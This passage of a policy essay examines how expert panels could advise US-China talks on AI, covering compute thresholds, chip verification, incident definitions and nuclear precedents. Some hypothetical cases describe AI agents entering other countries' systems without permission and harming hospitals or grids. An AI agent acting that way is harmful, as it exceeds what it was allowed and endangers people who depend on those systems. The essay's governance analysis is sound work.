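These forecasts differ partly because they describe different events, but a president could still find a reputable adviser to support almost any timetable. Specialists also disagree about the danger. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposed treaties, notes that some experts think a loss of human control could end in extinction, while others doubt that it is likely or close.

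A panel can be useful without resolving these disputes. People who disagree about the risk of human extinction from AI can still agree that a company should tell the government when its AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers.

### Evidence that companies own

Companies that sell AI own much of the newest evidence about it. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) points out that Yoshua Bengio's international report relied on published sources and had no way to use confidential data. A panel limited to published sources may describe last year's models. If companies do share their data, the panel depends on what they choose to show it.

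Developers say they know best how to bring out a model's full abilities in testing, but they may not want to find a danger that would delay a product. The bomb makers who advised Eisenhower also had a stake in nuclear testing, but his government paid for their laboratories and could order them to open their files.

Advice on AI can also go out of date quickly. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the American lead over China at about seven months. The UN's climate panel takes five to seven years to produce a full assessment. Small panels can work much faster. The atomic energy board of 1946 and the Colombian jurists each finished in about seven weeks. The greater risk is that governments will take a year to act on a report that was accurate for only a few months.

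### What inspectors could check

Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge a model. Most treaty proposals therefore set a threshold for the computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Developers who crossed it would face extra rules or a ban.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) describes how governments might enforce such rules. Companies would announce large training runs in advance, and auditors would compare the announcements with reports of how busy each data centre was. One proposal is to send a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not respond in time may be working on a secret training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is busy without seeing what it is computing. No international agreement yet relies on these methods.

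The amount of computation used to train a model is also a rough guide to its danger. The proposed thresholds that Scholefield and colleagues collected run from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI used about 2 × 10²¹ operations to train its 2019 model GPT-2, so the lowest threshold would cover it.

Better algorithms weaken any fixed limit on computation. If they each year halve the computation needed for a given level of ability, then after three years a limit of 10²⁵ operations would permit a model as capable as one that needed 8 × 10²⁵ when the treaty began.

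Tests of the models measure ability more directly, but small changes in a question's wording can change the score, and nobody can anticipate every way a model might cause harm. Scholefield and colleagues quote Britain's AI Security Institute as saying that current tests cannot certify a system as safe. They also summarize the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a low score can be more informative to officials than a high one. A model that cannot answer questions about biology is unlikely to help anyone make a biological weapon, but a model that answers them all may still be of little use in a laboratory. Righetti suggests designing tests that would persuade officials to act, such as a randomized trial of whether non-experts could make such a weapon.

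Finke describes a trade-off between accuracy and verifiability. Governments can check whether a training run exceeded a limit, but they learn little about risk from that. They care more about whether a model is safe, and nobody can yet check that reliably. AI verification is roughly where nuclear test verification was in 1958, when experts could describe a monitoring system but no one had run it.

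### Leaders, rival experts and legislatures

The remaining conditions depend more on politics. Scott Bessent and He Lifeng, who handled the AI talks in 2026, offer a short route to both leaders, but no scientific panel is publicly known to use it.

Advisers could influence how the US-China channel for AI incidents works, but would find it much harder to persuade Trump to limit training. Before the September summit he said of super intelligence, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). But he accepted an incident channel, and neither he nor Xi has publicly committed to a particular way of running it.

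The condition that the other side has its own experts is met fairly well. China has no official national institute for AI safety, but Scholefield and colleagues cite research that found five Chinese institutions that together do similar work. Their staff could check an American technical claim without having to trust the US government.

Domestic support is less certain, especially for a treaty, which the Senate would have to approve. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, which makes it harder for Trump to deliver what he promises Xi. He could make an agreement without Senate approval, but the next president could abandon it just as easily, as Trump did with the Iran agreement.

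### Choices in designing a panel

A panel appointed for one question can focus entirely on the clause holding up a negotiation. But AI will keep raising new questions, and members of a standing panel would not have to relearn the subject each time. However, a standing panel is easier for a leader to ignore or abolish, as Nixon showed in 1973.

Pouget and colleagues would divide the work between two bodies because they think a single organization would struggle to combine broad participation with speed. A UN process would involve governments closely and report every few years on benefits as well as risks, while independent scientists would write an annual report on the most advanced systems. The two bodies could contradict each other, so Pouget and colleagues suggest sharing some staff and advisers.

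Finke considers a more powerful body, a standing council whose approval governments would need before relaxing a treaty's limits. Ministers might then disagree with the council on questions that science cannot settle, for example because they feared unemployment more than rogue systems. They might also refuse to sign a treaty that gave outsiders the final decision. Finke recommends limits for a fixed period, during which a new organization would work out the conditions for relaxing them. Finke also recommends a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

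Whether to publish the advice is a separate choice. In private, experts can discuss secret test results and tell a president, without embarrassing him, that his policy will fail. But secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch, as it did with the overestimate of Soviet earthquakes and Leslie Groves's forecast of a long atomic monopoly. Publication lets outsiders find errors, but it also shows a foreign government the panel's doubts before talks begin. A panel on AI could publish its reasoning and withhold only the details that would help an attacker.

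In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) propose a compromise on company experts. They would bar current employees and well-paid consultants from the main expert committee but admit former employees. A separate industry council would comment on drafts, and each working group of 15 to 20 people could include up to three experts with industry ties, at most a fifth of the group. But if those three are the only members who have seen the newest models, they could still dominate the discussion.

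A panel that requires consensus may avoid difficult points to produce a text that everyone accepts. Governments must approve the climate panel's summaries line by line, and Pouget and colleagues note that critics accuse the panel of making optimistic predictions for the sake of compromise. The first version of Bengio's report allowed dissent, and Ireland's representative dissented on the grounds that its tone was "excessively negative".

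Under the plan by Morse and colleagues, a council of 40 governments could change the experts' wording only with a two-thirds majority, or 27 votes, so 14 governments could block a change. Any government could add a footnote of dissent. Recorded dissent helps opponents of the advice, but it also shows a leader how uncertain the advice is. Recording dissent is probably better for a panel that advises one government. If two rivals want a definition they can both use, the people writing it eventually have to agree on the words.

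Washington and Beijing could also appoint matching panels and have them meet, as Western and Soviet-bloc scientists did at Geneva in 1958. Each side could then test the other's claims, but might have to reveal how its own systems work. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, describes a study by Ding of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that sharing complex safety technology required a high degree of trust, because it could expose secrets. The panels might do better to begin with definitions and testing methods, which reveal less.

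Finally, governments could put experts on the negotiating team, as they did for the Iran agreement. This would suit AI talks because a new model could change the technical facts partway through. But these experts would have to defend their government's position, and company employees would also have a commercial interest. Staff from government testing centres are the obvious candidates because they don't work for AI companies and some have examined unreleased models.

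### Defining an AI incident

Trump and Xi could ask six specialists, three from each country, to define which AI incidents their governments must report to each other. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) describes the proposed channel as a way to flag incidents that threaten national security. That description is vague enough that it might cover almost any computer intrusion or almost none. As of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

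The panel could start from specialists' suggestions in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Paul Triolo thought a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that entered a Chinese university's website and did nothing there would fit Triolo's description but not Chan's.

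Suppose American AI agents enter Chinese systems 500 times a year and do serious harm five times. If Washington reports every entry, 99 per cent of its alerts will concern entries that did no serious harm, and Chinese officials may stop reading them. If it waits for proof of harm, the warning may arrive after a hospital has closed. The panel might recommend an alert whenever an agent enters a system that runs a hospital, bank or power grid in the other country, even if it has done no damage. That rule would not have covered July's attack on Hugging Face unless the agents had also entered such a system in China.

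The recommendation would then have to pass the five steps from advice to settlement.

1. The advice reaches the leaders. Bessent and He could take it to them directly. It fails here if an aide removes the list of systems because it looks too technical for a summit.
2. The leaders' positions change. Both already want a channel, but they also have to accept that it will sometimes carry news that embarrasses them. Trump might refuse to report an American company's accident to China before its cause is clear.
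3. The governments adopt the advice. Companies would have to report incidents to their own governments first, which in the United States would probably require a law. Intelligence agencies might object that an alert could reveal how they learned of an intrusion.
4. The two sides accept the same text. Chinese officials might see questions about an accident as an attempt to learn about their laboratories. Washington reduced one source of conflict by keeping chip export controls out of its proposal, as Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports.
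5. The agreement lasts. Congress might reject the reporting law. Or the channel might open, and one government might then learn of a serious accident from a newspaper and stop trusting it. VOA reports Triolo's view that the channel's survival would depend on how well both sides protected sensitive information.

The panel could settle the technical part of each question, but a political choice would remain.

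| Question | What the panel could settle | What only leaders could settle |
|---|---|---|
| What must a government report? | Which signs show that an agent acted without permission | Whether to include deliberate attacks by their own agencies |
| How serious must it be? | Which systems would cause the most harm if they failed | How many embarrassing reports they will tolerate |
| How soon? | How quickly engineers can confirm an intrusion | Whether to warn the other side before knowing the cause |
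| What should the alert contain? | What the other side needs to know to stop the agent | Whether to identify the company or reveal a secret source |
| Who should receive it? | What skills the staff need | When to wake the president |
| What happens next? | How to contain the damage | Whether to believe that it was an accident |

Accidents would be especially hard to tell apart from attacks. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that incidents fall into these two groups, but a government that has just lost a power station may not know which it faces. It would have little reason to believe its rival's assurance without evidence. The panel could say in advance what evidence would help, such as records of the agent's instructions, but only the leaders could agree to hand it over. Sisson added that both leaders should hear quickly about any incident affecting nuclear command systems.

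### Whether nuclear history is a good guide

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison object that a nuclear weapon has one purpose, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. They add that private companies develop AI and that software is hard to detect.

Private ownership of frontier AI is a serious difference from 1946, when the US government owned the American bombs and the plants that made them. Belfield replies that international rules could focus on five to ten of the biggest companies. The ozone treaty is a closer precedent on this point, because governments restricted chemicals that private firms made. But one of those firms, DuPont, expected to profit from substitutes, while an AI company has no obvious substitute for a more capable model.

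Software is easy to copy, which weakens the comparison further. A country that wanted a bomb in 1946 had to find uranium and build large plants, while someone who steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) needs neither. Belfield answers that training a frontier model still takes large, visible data centres, and that the chip supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

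He accepts that his argument would be much weaker if algorithms improved greatly or developers could spread training across many sites. It also applies mainly to building new models, because controls on data centres cannot recover a model that someone has already copied. Nuclear history is therefore more useful for thinking about who can build an advanced system than about how to stop one from spreading.

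AI has also had no event like Hiroshima. Finke argues that governments accepted burdensome nuclear inspections because they believed war would be unbearable, and assumes that leaders negotiating a limit on AI would fear AI about as much. Trump has shown no such fear in public. But even the bombing of Hiroshima did not produce an agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe found that radical plans for international control won broad support after 1944, but that this support was sometimes tenuous and cynical. Governments did agree to the ozone treaty, and they based it on a forecast.

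Hatz's main reply to the critics is that a comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. It can supply concepts, show that governments once took radical proposals seriously, and help identify plans that are likely to fail. For example, Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work she reviews, argue that Moscow saw the Baruch Plan as a way to preserve American dominance. China would have the same reason to reject an AI treaty that fixed the American lead in place.

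### Laws, public pressure and accidents

Some people think governments should regulate AI at home before they worry about treaties. In a discussion recorded in *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit* (Hendrix, 2026), Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations argued for relying on American strengths such as openness, due process and accountability. She said officials had rushed the permits for a data centre in Memphis, with terrible results for people living nearby. Officials could have protected them by following existing rules.

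The case for domestic law is strong because Congress can regulate the leading American companies without China's consent. But Scholefield and colleagues report three arguments for international agreements: the hardware supply chain is global, harm from AI crosses borders, and competition may lead governments to neglect safety.

Public pressure may influence leaders more than a panel can, as protests against fallout did before the 1963 test ban. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the public can push governments towards cooperation but is often poorly informed and easy to manipulate.

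Accidents can change policy faster still. Hendrix describes members of Congress rapidly drafting AI bills in September 2026, some in response to headlines about recent incidents. Leaders learn from an accident that they have a problem, but not what to do about it, and they may have only days to decide. If a panel defined AI incidents now, its work might have little effect until a serious incident occurred, but officials would then have a definition ready to use, much as Congress had a commission's plan available after September 2001.
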